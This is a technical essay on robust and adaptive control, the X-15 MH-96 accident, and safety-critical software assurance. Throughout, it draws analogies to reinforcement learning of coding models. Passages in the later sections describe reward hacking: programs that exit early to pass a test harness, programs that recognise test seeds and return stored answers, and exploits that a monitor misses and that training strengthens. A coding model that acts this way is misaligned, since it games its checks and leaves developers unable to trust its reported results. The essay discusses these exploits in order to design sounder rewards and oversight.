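P₀ is the nominal model, the engineer's best description of the plant. W gives the largest possible error at each frequency, as a fraction of the nominal response. Δ can be any stable system whose gain never exceeds 1. Together these define an uncertainty set of all plants that differ from the nominal model by no more than W. W is usually small at low frequencies and large at high ones, because models tend to leave out fast effects such as vibration.

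The small-gain condition tells the engineer whether a controller K will stabilise every plant in the set. Let L = P₀K be the nominal loop and T = L/(1 + L). The condition is

$$|W(j\omega)\,T(j\omega)|<1\quad\text{at every frequency }\omega$$

This works because the error Δ acts like a separate box connected to the rest of the loop, and a signal that leaves the box returns to it multiplied by WT. If the signal always comes back smaller, it dies out, however Δ changes its timing. If the magnitude of WT reaches 1 at some frequency, the set contains a plant whose error shifts the signal's timing so that it never dies out, and the controller fails to stabilize that plant. The condition is therefore no stricter than necessary, as long as the engineer wants to cover the whole set.

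In the loop from the disk-margin paper, T peaks at about 2.06, so the loop stays stable under every error of up to 48% of the nominal response, but at least one error of 49% would destabilise it. The loop's gain margin of 3.6 allows an error of 260% only if the error is purely an increase in gain.

The H-infinity norm of a response is its peak over all frequencies. In H-infinity control, the designer looks for the controller that minimises this peak for a chosen response. That response usually combines WT with a measure of performance, so that one number covers both. The method minimises the worst case, whereas LQG minimises an average. It also assumes that a disturbance always occurs at the most damaging frequency, which Doyle admits would seem misguided on its own. Researchers accepted the compromise on performance because it let them handle disturbances and model errors with the same mathematics.

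### Errors with a known structure

An uncertainty set can include plants that could never exist, and a controller that has to handle them all may be needlessly cautious. Dahleh and colleagues describe a plant with separate errors in two places. The basic small-gain condition treats them as one large error that can carry a signal from either place to the other.

Suppose one error is in an actuator and the other in a sensor. At the worst frequency, the rest of the loop carries signals from the sensor error to the actuator error with a gain of 5, and back with a gain of 0.05. The basic condition uses the larger gain and guarantees stability only for errors below 0.2. But a signal must pass through both errors to return to its starting point. The gain around the loop is therefore 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 times the product of the two errors, which cannot reach 1 if both errors are below 2. Using the known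 structure raises the guaranteed margin tenfold, from 0.2 to 2.

The structured singular value, μ, generalises this calculation. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error that has the permitted structure and destabilises the loop. In the example μ is 0.5, while the basic condition in effect uses 5. According to Safonov and Fan, Doyle introduced the term in 1982, two years after Safonov defined its reciprocal as a stability margin. An efficient calculation gives μ exactly for up to three separate errors of this kind, but for more it gives an upper bound, which can still be somewhat too cautious.

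Testing errors one at a time has the opposite fault, because it can miss errors that make the system unstable. The military specification that Lehtomaki and colleagues quote required engineers to vary one feedback path while holding the others at their nominal values. But when an aircraft changes speed or altitude, all of its control surfaces become more or less effective together. Their paper describes a two-channel system that, when tested one channel at a time, seems to have an unlimited upward gain margin and a phase margin of 106 degrees. If the second channel's command affects the first output with a strength of 100, a stray signal of about 4% from the first channel's command into the second can destabilise the system.

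### What the guarantee leaves out

A robust controller stabilises every plant in the uncertainty set, but stability is not guaranteed for plants outside it. If the engineer has allowed for a 50% error at some frequency and the real error is 60%, the loop may or may not be stable.

The engineer therefore has to choose the set well, and mathematics can't settle that choice. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) states that no mathematical model matches a physical system exactly. The set should at least cover every response observed in experiments. Ideally it would cover every response the system could produce, but nobody can check that, so using the design always takes what the book calls a "leap of faith".

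The standard sets also assume that a plant responds in proportion to its commands, but real actuators have limited range and speed. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, points out that such actuators can stabilise an unstable plant only near its operating point, and a large enough disturbance pushes the plant too far away for them to bring it back. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter aircraft, crashed on landing in 1989 because its control surfaces could not move as fast as the controller commanded. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993.

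Stein reads the Chernobyl accident the same way. The reactor was unstable at low power, but only written rules, which the operators could override, prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the accident, the operators ran it at 200 megawatts, with most of the control rods withdrawn and some automatic shutdown circuits switched off. When the power began to climb, the remaining controls moved at full speed but were still too slow.

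### The price of a margin

The sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after feedback. If S is 0.1, feedback removes 90% of the disturbance, and if S is 2, feedback doubles it. Good performance needs a small S and tolerance of model error needs a small T, but the two always add up to 1, so they cannot both be small at the same frequency. At frequencies where the model is poor, the controller therefore has to do little, which leaves disturbances largely uncorrected.

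For the same reason, a controller designed for a set of plants generally performs worse on the nominal plant than one designed for that plant alone. An engineer can narrow the set by letting the controller adjust itself during operation, but self-adjusting controllers have their own stability problems.

Bode's integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, sets a limit that no controller can escape. For a loop whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

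$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

The terms on the right are the growth rates of the open loop's unstable modes. If there are none, the right side is zero, so any reduction in sensitivity at some frequencies must be balanced by an increase at others. Halving S between 0 and 10 radians per second contributes −6.9 to the integral. To balance that, S could double over another 10 radians per second, or rise by about 7% over 100. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move it but not remove it.

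The dirt can't be spread thinly over an arbitrarily wide range of frequencies, because the loop would have to follow its design precisely over that whole range. Real hardware does so only up to some limit, which Stein calls the available bandwidth.

His main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its unstable mode grew at a rate of 6 per second. The designers wanted good performance up to 3 radians per second, and Stein put the available bandwidth at 40. For a simple idealised sensitivity curve, the lowest possible peak is

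$$\exp\left(\frac{6\pi+3}{40}\right)\approx 1.73$$

A stable aircraft with the same requirements would have a peak of 1.08. Stein could get a phase margin of at most 35 degrees from a realistic version of the curve, but the requirement was 45. Several design teams had argued over the problem for years, and none found a controller that met the requirement. The X-29 flew under a waiver and completed 374 test flights without incident. Engineers understood why the margin was low and measured it in flight, which distinguishes the waiver from NASA's reasoning about the Challenger's O-rings, though the two can look similar.

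In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, NASA engineer Grauer (2025) checks the calculation against detailed models of the aircraft and confirms phase margins of about 35 degrees in the least stable flight condition he examined. However, he finds that the available bandwidth depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had assumed that the hardware fixes it. Extra compensation in the X-29's control law raised the bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second. A high sensitivity peak also doesn't prove that the gain and phase margins are poor. The X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, had high peaks but acceptable margins. Grauer considers the method useful for insight but too imprecise for design, although the integral itself is exact. His numerical check on one X-29 model agreed with it to four decimal places.

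### Reinforcement learning on Doyle's problem

A learning algorithm given Doyle's problem can learn the same kind of fragile controller. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) turned a version of the problem into a reinforcement-learning task in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using the negative of the cost as the reward. For their settings, the optimal LQG controller becomes unstable if the gain rises by 0.07%.

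The policy had four adjustable numbers and no built-in knowledge of the plant. The algorithm started from 30,000 random settings and improved each one in 100 small steps. Calculating the expected reward exactly, instead of estimating it from simulations, saved time. The best policy had a cost only 8.3% above the optimum, but it became unstable if the gain rose by about 1.1% or fell by 3.7%. A robot trained this way in simulation might fail on real hardware, or work on one machine and fail on another of the same type.

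Adding more random disturbance during training makes the margins even smaller in this problem. A disturbance enters the loop from outside, while an error in the gain acts on every signal that goes round the loop. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the control action during training by a random factor within 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of 1. Wider ranges gave larger margins but worse performance, so the designer can use the range to decide how much performance to give up for robustness.

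The same method worked on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. Without the perturbations, the learned policies came close to the optimal cost, but the gain changes they could tolerate ranged from 31% down to 1.3%. These policies were too simple to copy the optimal LQG controller, so a policy can be fragile without matching that controller.

Both tests used simulated plants with few variables, and the paper doesn't prove that the method works in general. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, instead used a real pendulum. They measured a learned controller's margins directly by scaling or delaying its actions until it failed, then searched for the best trade-offs between margin and performance. Measuring margins this way requires a clear test of failure but no model of the plant.

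### Errors in the model and errors in the reward

All of this work assumes that the cost function is correct and deals with errors in the model of the world. In Doyle's problem, the designer really does want q(x₁ + x₂)² + u² to be small, but is uncertain how the plant will respond. With the coding reward, the designer may know exactly how the computer and test harness behave, but the reward for an early exit is 1 when it should be 0.

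Training on varied environments does not correct an error in the reward. Suppose a developer varies the wording of each problem, the test inputs and the computer's speed. If the harness checks only the exit code, a program that exits early still scores 1 in every variant, while a genuine solution may fail in some of them. A training method that rewards good performance in the worst variant would then favour the exploit.

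Venkataraman and Seiler discuss changing the reward only as another way to get a more robust controller. On Doyle's problem, the margins shrink as the penalty on errors grows. They note that the effect of changing the reward may be hard to predict in more complex problems, and they prefer to perturb the gain directly.

They could also detect the fragility without relying on the reward, by checking whether the loop stayed stable when the gain changed. Stability has a definition that doesn't involve the cost. The reward alone didn't reveal the problem, because the learned policy's cost was close to the best possible. For a coding model, running the tests is the most obvious check, but it isn't independent because the tests are the flawed reward. An independent check has to come from somewhere else, such as a reviewer who reads the program.

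A reward designer could in principle treat the harness as a faulty sensor and include its errors in the uncertainty set. Control engineers routinely allow for sensor errors, but the experiment on Doyle's problem calculated the reward from the plant's true state and gave only the policy a noisy measurement. A coding reward is calculated from the harness's measurement, and an early exit changes the score by its full range. If the set allows an error that large for every program, the score can't be used to tell which programs work. A useful set would have to limit which programs the harness can misjudge, or list a few reward functions that the designer might have intended.

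## Controllers that adjust themselves and use up their margin

An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs, in response to measurements of the plant. It can therefore fit the particular plant it controls, whereas a robust controller keeps the same settings for every plant in its uncertainty set. Adaptive control is the closest precedent in engineering for a learning system, because the designer approves a rule for changing the controller without knowing exactly which controller will result.

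The best-documented failure of such a rule involved the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968.

### The MH-96 controller

The X-15 flew through both thick air and near vacuum. A small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply at high speed in thick air but did almost nothing near the top of its climb. Two of the three X-15s used gains that stayed fixed unless the pilot changed them. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that adjusted its own gains.

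NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the controller worked. When the pilot moved the stick, an electronic model calculated how fast an ideal aircraft would rotate in response, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller subtracted the measured rate of rotation, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A higher gain made the X-15 follow the model more closely, but too high a gain would make the loop oscillate.

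The MH-96 used the loop's oscillation to set the gain. A filter passed only the part of the control signal near the frequency at which the loop would start to oscillate, and a circuit compared the size of that part with a preset level. Motors turned the gain down if it was larger and up if it was smaller. The gain therefore tended to rise until the loop was on the verge of instability, and to stay there. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the aim as a "minimum (nearly zero) gain margin".

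Suppose the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 0.4. A conventional design with a gain margin of 2 would run at 0.2, and the MH-96 would run close to 0.4. If the aircraft descends into thicker air and its tail surfaces become twice as effective, the limit falls to 0.2. The conventional loop is then at the edge of instability, but the MH-96's gain is nearly twice the limit until the motors turn it down.

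In return, the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data or sensors to measure air density. In a simulator, engineers changed the aircraft's stability so much that pilots could not fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96. The MH-96 also had two channels for each axis, and if one failed, the other's gain rose to compensate.

The MH-96 flew 65 times, starting in December 1961, and reached an altitude of 108 km. Only two lasting failures affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, when it damped the aircraft's oscillations earlier. In most other phases of flight, they rated the two systems about the same. Thompson and Welsh noted that the fixed-gain X-15s handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6 and doubted that ordinary aircraft needed an adaptive system.

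### How the gain could go wrong

In practice, the gain was usually off its target. Turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and the pilot's stick movements produced signals near the monitored frequency, which pushed the gain down. This seldom mattered, because even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling.

Too high a gain was more dangerous. A large, slow command could push the electronics to their limits and mask the oscillation, and the gain would then rise past the critical value. Play in the control linkage could also prevent the oscillation, even when the margin was already gone. During re-entry, the gain sometimes stayed at its maximum after the air had thickened, because the loop did not respond until a disturbance was large enough to take up the play.

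The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. On two flights, pitch control used all the available movement, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its last flight. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the motor of an experiment in the wingtip began to arc one minute after launch, at about 27 km. The electrical noise lasted nearly three minutes.

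The noise lowered the MH-96's gains. In thin air the X-15 steered with small rockets, which the controller switched on when the average gain rose above 90% and off when it fell below 60%. According to Thompson and Welsh, the rockets were therefore off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and Adams had no cockpit indication that they were off. He eventually switched to a separate manual rocket control. He then apparently misread an instrument that had two display modes, and turned the aircraft the wrong way. At about 73 km it was flying sideways, and it went into a spin.

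Adams came out of the spin at about 37 km, upside down and diving. The large commands and fast rotation had masked the oscillation signal, so the gains had climbed to their maximum. Seven seconds later, the pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed, leaving Adams without effective pitch or roll control. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and he was killed.

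### The dispute over the cause

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky blame the adaptive design. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin and developed an oscillation in its gain system. They conclude that the MH-96's gains were inadequate for such a large change, even with adaptation. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight with the same fault, and they infer that all of the X-15's flights would have been safe with one.

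That inference goes well beyond the evidence. The 80% loss is an assumption, and the model omits the steering rockets, whose failure to switch on was an important part of the real accident. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams did recover from his. A later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), more cautiously examines how the controller and aircraft together "might have led" to the crash.

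NASA re-examined the accident in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), which describes it as the only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. According to NASA's account of the review, the electrical fault started the accident and the control system contributed to it. Orr explained that the oscillation led to an accident because it combined with other failures.

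The hardware helped make the oscillation possible. An earlier controller had made the X-15's tail vibrate at its natural frequency. The MH-96 had much higher gains, so it needed a deep filter to block that frequency, and the filter delayed the control signal. NASA reported in 1971 that this delay caused other oscillations and that engineers had to compromise between blocking the vibration and limiting the delay. A control surface moving at its top speed also falls behind its command, which adds more delay, so a loop that is stable for small movements can keep oscillating once the movements become large.

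NASA's reviewers studied the oscillation with describing-function analysis, an old technique that represents a nonlinear part by a gain and a delay that depend on the size of the oscillation. Orr told NASA's engineering and safety centre that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem. The simulation by Dydek and colleagues was poorly suited to testing the effects of the filter and the rate limit. It limited how far the surfaces could move but apparently not how fast, and Dydek (2007) notes in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* that he left out the filter because his model treated the airframe as rigid.

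Barshi and colleagues, including Orr, say the immediate cause was that the aircraft's systems and ground control failed to warn Adams about his instruments and controls. But they list among the contributing factors the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and an adaptive design that let a fault interfere with the pilot's control. They also attribute the break-up to the loads from the oscillation.

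Thompson and Welsh thought faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the instability, but that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such limitations. The hardware and the adaptation probably both contributed. The gain was high because the warning signal was masked, and the filter and slow actuators made a high gain dangerous.

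### Rohrs's counterexample

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several newer adaptive schemes were stable, but *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the proofs assumed the designer knew an upper limit on the plant's complexity and how quickly its response falls off at high frequencies. This assumption is unrealistic because real plants always have fast effects that the model leaves out.

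In its simplest form, the rule that adjusts a gain k in these schemes is

$$k(t)=k_0+\gamma\int_0^t w(\tau)\,e(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here w is a measured signal, e is the difference between the plant's output and the desired output, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the error dies away, k settles. But suppose both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, such as w = b + c sin ωt and e = a sin ωt. Their product averages ac/2, so k grows on average by γac/2 per second while the wave continues.

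An oscillation in the pilot's or operator's commands can cause this growth if the plant doesn't match the desired response at that frequency. A disturbance in the measured output, such as mains hum, can also cause it, because the disturbance appears in both w and e. This disturbance can have any frequency or be a constant offset. As k grows, it eventually excites the fast effects that the model left out.

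In a standard example due to Rohrs, the designer models the plant as 2/(s + 1), but the real plant is

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

The second factor is close to 1 at low frequencies, so it hardly affects slow movements. The desired response is 3/(s + 3), which requires a feedback gain of 1. In the model, the loop is stable at any positive gain, but with the second factor included, it becomes unstable above a gain of about 17.

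Suppose a ripple of amplitude 0.1 persists in the measured output and γ is 1. The square of the ripple averages 0.005, so the gain rises by 0.005 per second and reaches 17 after about 53 minutes. For most of that time the plant would follow slow commands well. The loop starts with a gain margin of 17, far more than a conventional standard requires, and the adaptation uses all of it. The MH-96 at least had a mechanism for lowering its gain when it detected oscillation.

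In 1983 Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use these algorithms with confidence in practice. In the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) limited the conclusion to the algorithms as they appeared in the literature and called for research into how working adaptive systems differed from them.

### Repairs and their costs

Control theorists developed several ways to stop the drift. One is a dead zone, in which the controller stops adapting when the error is smaller than a chosen threshold. A threshold of just over 0.1 would stop the drift in the example, but the designer must know how large the disturbances can be, and the controller will no longer learn from errors below the threshold.

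Leakage pulls each setting back towards a nominal value. If the gain in the example leaked towards 1 at a rate of 0.001 per second for each unit of distance, the pull would balance the drift at a gain of about 6. The pull also acts when there is no disturbance, so it can hold the controller away from the best setting. The KL penalty in language-model training similarly pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, whether or not its departure from that policy is a hack.

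A third repair is a fixed bound on the settings. A maximum gain of 8 would preserve a gain margin of about 2, but to choose that maximum the designer needs some idea of where the real plant becomes unstable. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use bounds of this kind in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to guarantee robustness to unmodelled effects, for linear plants whose state variables can all be measured. The modern controller in the X-15 simulation also has bounded settings. Before adapting, it subtracts the error caused by saturated actuators, so it doesn't adjust its settings to correct for a physical limit.

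Sufficiently varied inputs can help too, because they give the controller enough information to find the right settings and keep them. Rohrs and colleagues warned that this is not a "panacea", because it may allow only an extremely small model error. The variation also has to be mainly at low frequencies, since high-frequency inputs can themselves cause the instability.

Another approach separates adaptation from the decision to use its result. In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Rosa, Shamma and colleagues), the adaptive rule proposes a controller, and a second layer accepts or rejects that controller based on its recent record.

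Conventional gain and phase margins do not apply while a controller is adapting, because the loop is then nonlinear. Dydek's thesis measures substitute margins in simulation by increasing a fault or delay until the aircraft fails. In one flight condition, the adaptive controller tolerated a much greater loss of control effectiveness than the fixed controller it was built on.

NASA later used some of the X-15's ideas in its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed-gain controller provides most of the control. An adaptive layer raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. The designers kept the adaptation simple enough to relate to conventional stability margins. In 2013, NASA tested the system on an F/A-18 aircraft over more than 100 simulated launch trajectories.

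### Training until a monitor gives a warning

A process that improves performance until a warning appears uses up all of its margin except what the warning signal protects. Adaptation can still be safe if something else limits it, such as a bound on the gain. But the MH-96's record before November 1967 was little evidence that it would be safe on a flight in which large signals masked the oscillation long enough for the gains to reach their maximum.

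A developer can run reinforcement learning in much the same way. Suppose a monitor model reads the coding model's programs and flags any that exit early. The developer keeps training for higher reward while flags are rare, and stops when they become common. The coding model may also write programs that recognise the tests' random seeds and return stored answers, as one solution in Rajan's audit did. If the monitor doesn't flag these, training will reinforce them while the flag rate stays low.

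The early controller for β, the weight of the KL penalty, had a similar limitation, because divergence from the reference policy doesn't show whether the model has learned to solve more problems or to cheat on more tests.

The MH-96 adjusted one gain for each axis, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a whole model. The MH-96's adjustment rule also did not favour gains that hid the oscillation; the pilot's commands and the aircraft's motion masked it. In reinforcement learning, if the developer also lowers the reward for flagged programs, exploits that the monitor misses receive more reward than those it catches, so training can make the warning signal less reliable. The size of this effect depends on the size of the penalty and how often the monitor detects each exploit.

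Lowering the gain in time could restore the MH-96's stability margin, but stopping a training run does not remove an exploit that the model has already learned. The developer can return to an earlier saved copy of the model, but needs to know which copy came before the exploit. Adams had 24 seconds between leaving the spin and the start of the break-up, while a developer can pause training for as long as necessary and examine the model with tests that are not used in the reward.

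## How safety-critical software matches assurance to the consequence of failure

A steel hanger designed for twice its expected load will survive a load 50% heavier than expected, but software has no such reserve. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a program that used the vertical coordinate of the wrong point in a calculation. The program gave wrong results in 1,297 of a million tests, and no part of it could have been made 50% stronger to prevent them.

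Over-design works when engineers can identify a stress, and when a structure that survives a heavy load will also survive a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software normally lacks both properties. It fails on particular combinations of events, and two nearly identical inputs can give completely different results. Software also does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start, as Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and its failures look random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random.

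Engineers who write safety-critical software decide how much work to put into finding and preventing faults based on the harm a failure could do, because they can't add a margin to the program.

### From a hazard to an assurance level

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, listing the aircraft's functions and working out what would happen if each one stopped or gave a wrong result. They then assign the software an assurance level based on the worst effect it could contribute to, and that level determines how many objectives the developers have to meet.

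| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Objectives | Target for the aircraft system, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | below 1 in a billion |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | B | 69 | below 1 in 10 million |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | C | 62 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | D | 26 | below 1 in 1,000 |
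| No effect on safety | E | 0 | none |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires someone other than the developer to check 30 objectives, compared with 18 at level B. The tests must also be more thorough. Suppose a program lowers the landing gear if the pilot commands it and the speed is low, or if an emergency switch is on. At level C, the tests must run every statement, and a single test that lowers the gear may be enough. Level B also requires a test in which the gear stays up. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests.

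IEC 61508 is a general standard for computer-based safety systems. It covers roughly everything except avionics and medical equipment, according to *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011). Its approach is to estimate a risk and reduce it until it is acceptable. The older approach was to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, which people came to regard as an endless task.

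Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will accept a rupture once in 50,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands. The shutdown therefore needs safety integrity level (SIL) 3, which covers failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands. SIL 4, the highest level, is ten times stricter. For a system that acts continuously, SIL 4 means a dangerous failure rate between one in 100 million hours and one in a billion hours.

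These numbers are targets for the whole system, like the reliability targets for structures. Engineers calculate how often hardware will fail and compare the result with the target, but they do not normally calculate a failure rate for the code. Instead, a higher SIL under IEC 61508 calls for more rigorous development methods. Littlewood and Strigini report that the billion-hour target for airliners excluded software faults, and that an earlier version of DO-178 set no error rates for software because nobody could estimate them with enough confidence.

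Littlewood and Strigini argue that a target based on an analysis of the risk to passengers should cover every cause of failure, including design faults. Their 2011 paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL) proves about the finished system. Good practice makes faults less likely, but there was little hard evidence of how much less.

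A reward function can be compared to a development tool, such as a compiler, because it shapes the product but isn't part of it. Under DO-178C, developers must either verify a tool's output or qualify the tool, and qualification requires more evidence when the software is more critical. Similarly, a reward designer can either establish that the reward is sound or check the trained policy by other means. The required level of assurance would depend on where the policy will be used, so a flawed reward for programming puzzles matters more if the same model will later administer a hospital's servers.

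### Testing for a billion hours

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion hours (340,000 years) without a failure.

Butler and Finelli use a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A system that just met it would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

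Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free test should lead someone to believe. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a program will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

$$P=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 but only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving another million. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion more hours must first observe a billion hours without failure. An engineer could start with a more favourable opinion of the program, but almost all of the final confidence would then come from that opinion rather than from the test.

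Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the process enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Frequent faults appear early, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

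Tests can be much faster for a system that receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 1.3 years. Faster computers have since made simulated testing more practical. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini welcome this but say it makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test harness can be trusted and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

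Those doubts are central to reward design. A laboratory can run millions of generated programs through a harness in a few days, but it needs to check the harness itself. To estimate how often the harness wrongly passes a program, someone must judge the programs independently, which is much slower than running them. The sample must also resemble the programs that the harness will score later, but training keeps changing what the policy writes.

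### Three versions and a vote

If no single program can be shown to be reliable enough, engineers might use N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about once in 100 hours.

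Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program to decide from radar points whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, in which all 27 ran on the same million inputs. A trusted extra version supplied the right answers.

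The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates from the published failure rates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, several students forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the middle point listed first.

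People working separately can make the same mistakes because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version has a 10% chance of failing on each hard input, and no version fails on the rest. A single version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two particular versions would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they do so on one in 10,000.

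The students were mostly inexperienced and the task was small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial software. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many had used the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

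Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad version accounts for more than half of the single-version failures, and two sound versions can always outvote it. Voting did not correct the shared mistake, so the worst groups, in which at least two members had the same fault, still failed on 419 inputs.

A reward designer could similarly let three graders vote on each program. If all three rely on the exit code, they will all wrongly pass a program that exits early. Training also makes shared faults more damaging than they were in these experiments, where hard inputs appeared at a fixed rate. If the graders share a fault that affects one program in 10,000 at the start of training, the reward will make such programs more common. Graders that work in different ways, such as a test harness and a reviewer who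 reads the code, should share fewer faults. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for failures that designs have in common and change the designs to remove them, rather than trusting separate teams to produce different designs by chance.

### Schedules that drop minor tasks

Aircraft and cars often run critical and minor tasks on the same processor. Each task has a deadline, so engineers need an upper limit on its run time. The limit they can prove is often far above any time they have measured, because modern processors are complicated and a rare series of delays is hard to rule out. If engineers planned every task around its proven limit, the processor would be idle much of the time.

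In mixed-criticality scheduling, which Steve Vestal of Honeywell proposed in 2007, critical tasks have both an ordinary limit on their running time and a more cautious one. Suppose a processor works in cycles of 100 milliseconds. Its flight-control task normally takes at most 30 milliseconds and provably never more than 70, while a maintenance log takes 50. The two tasks fit in a cycle at the ordinary limit, where they need 80 milliseconds, but not at the proven limit, where they need 120.

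The scheduler runs flight control first. If flight control hasn't finished after 30 milliseconds, the scheduler cancels the log for that cycle and lets flight control continue. Flight control therefore meets a worst-case standard, while the log meets only a typical-case one. The engineers still have to show that the system can do without the log, because an assurance level reflects how much harm a wrong result could do, and a low level doesn't mean the system can skip the task.

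A reward designer could manage human review this way, since reviewers' time is also scarce. Reviewers would normally sample programs from every kind of training task. If they found hacks at more than a preset rate in the most sensitive tasks, such as writing code that handles passwords, the developer would suspend training on minor tasks and move all reviewers to the sensitive ones.

The scheduler can detect an overrun with a clock, which the task cannot influence. The test harness gives no such signal for a reward hack, so the developer depends on reviewers to notice one. Flight control can also exceed its ordinary limit and still finish on time, but training may already have reinforced a hack by the time a reviewer finds it.

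### A verified backup for an unverified controller

Run-time assurance lets a complex, unverified controller operate a machine. A simple monitor checks the machine's state, and a simple backup controller takes over before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup. The Simplex architecture, an early version of run-time assurance, dates from the 1990s.

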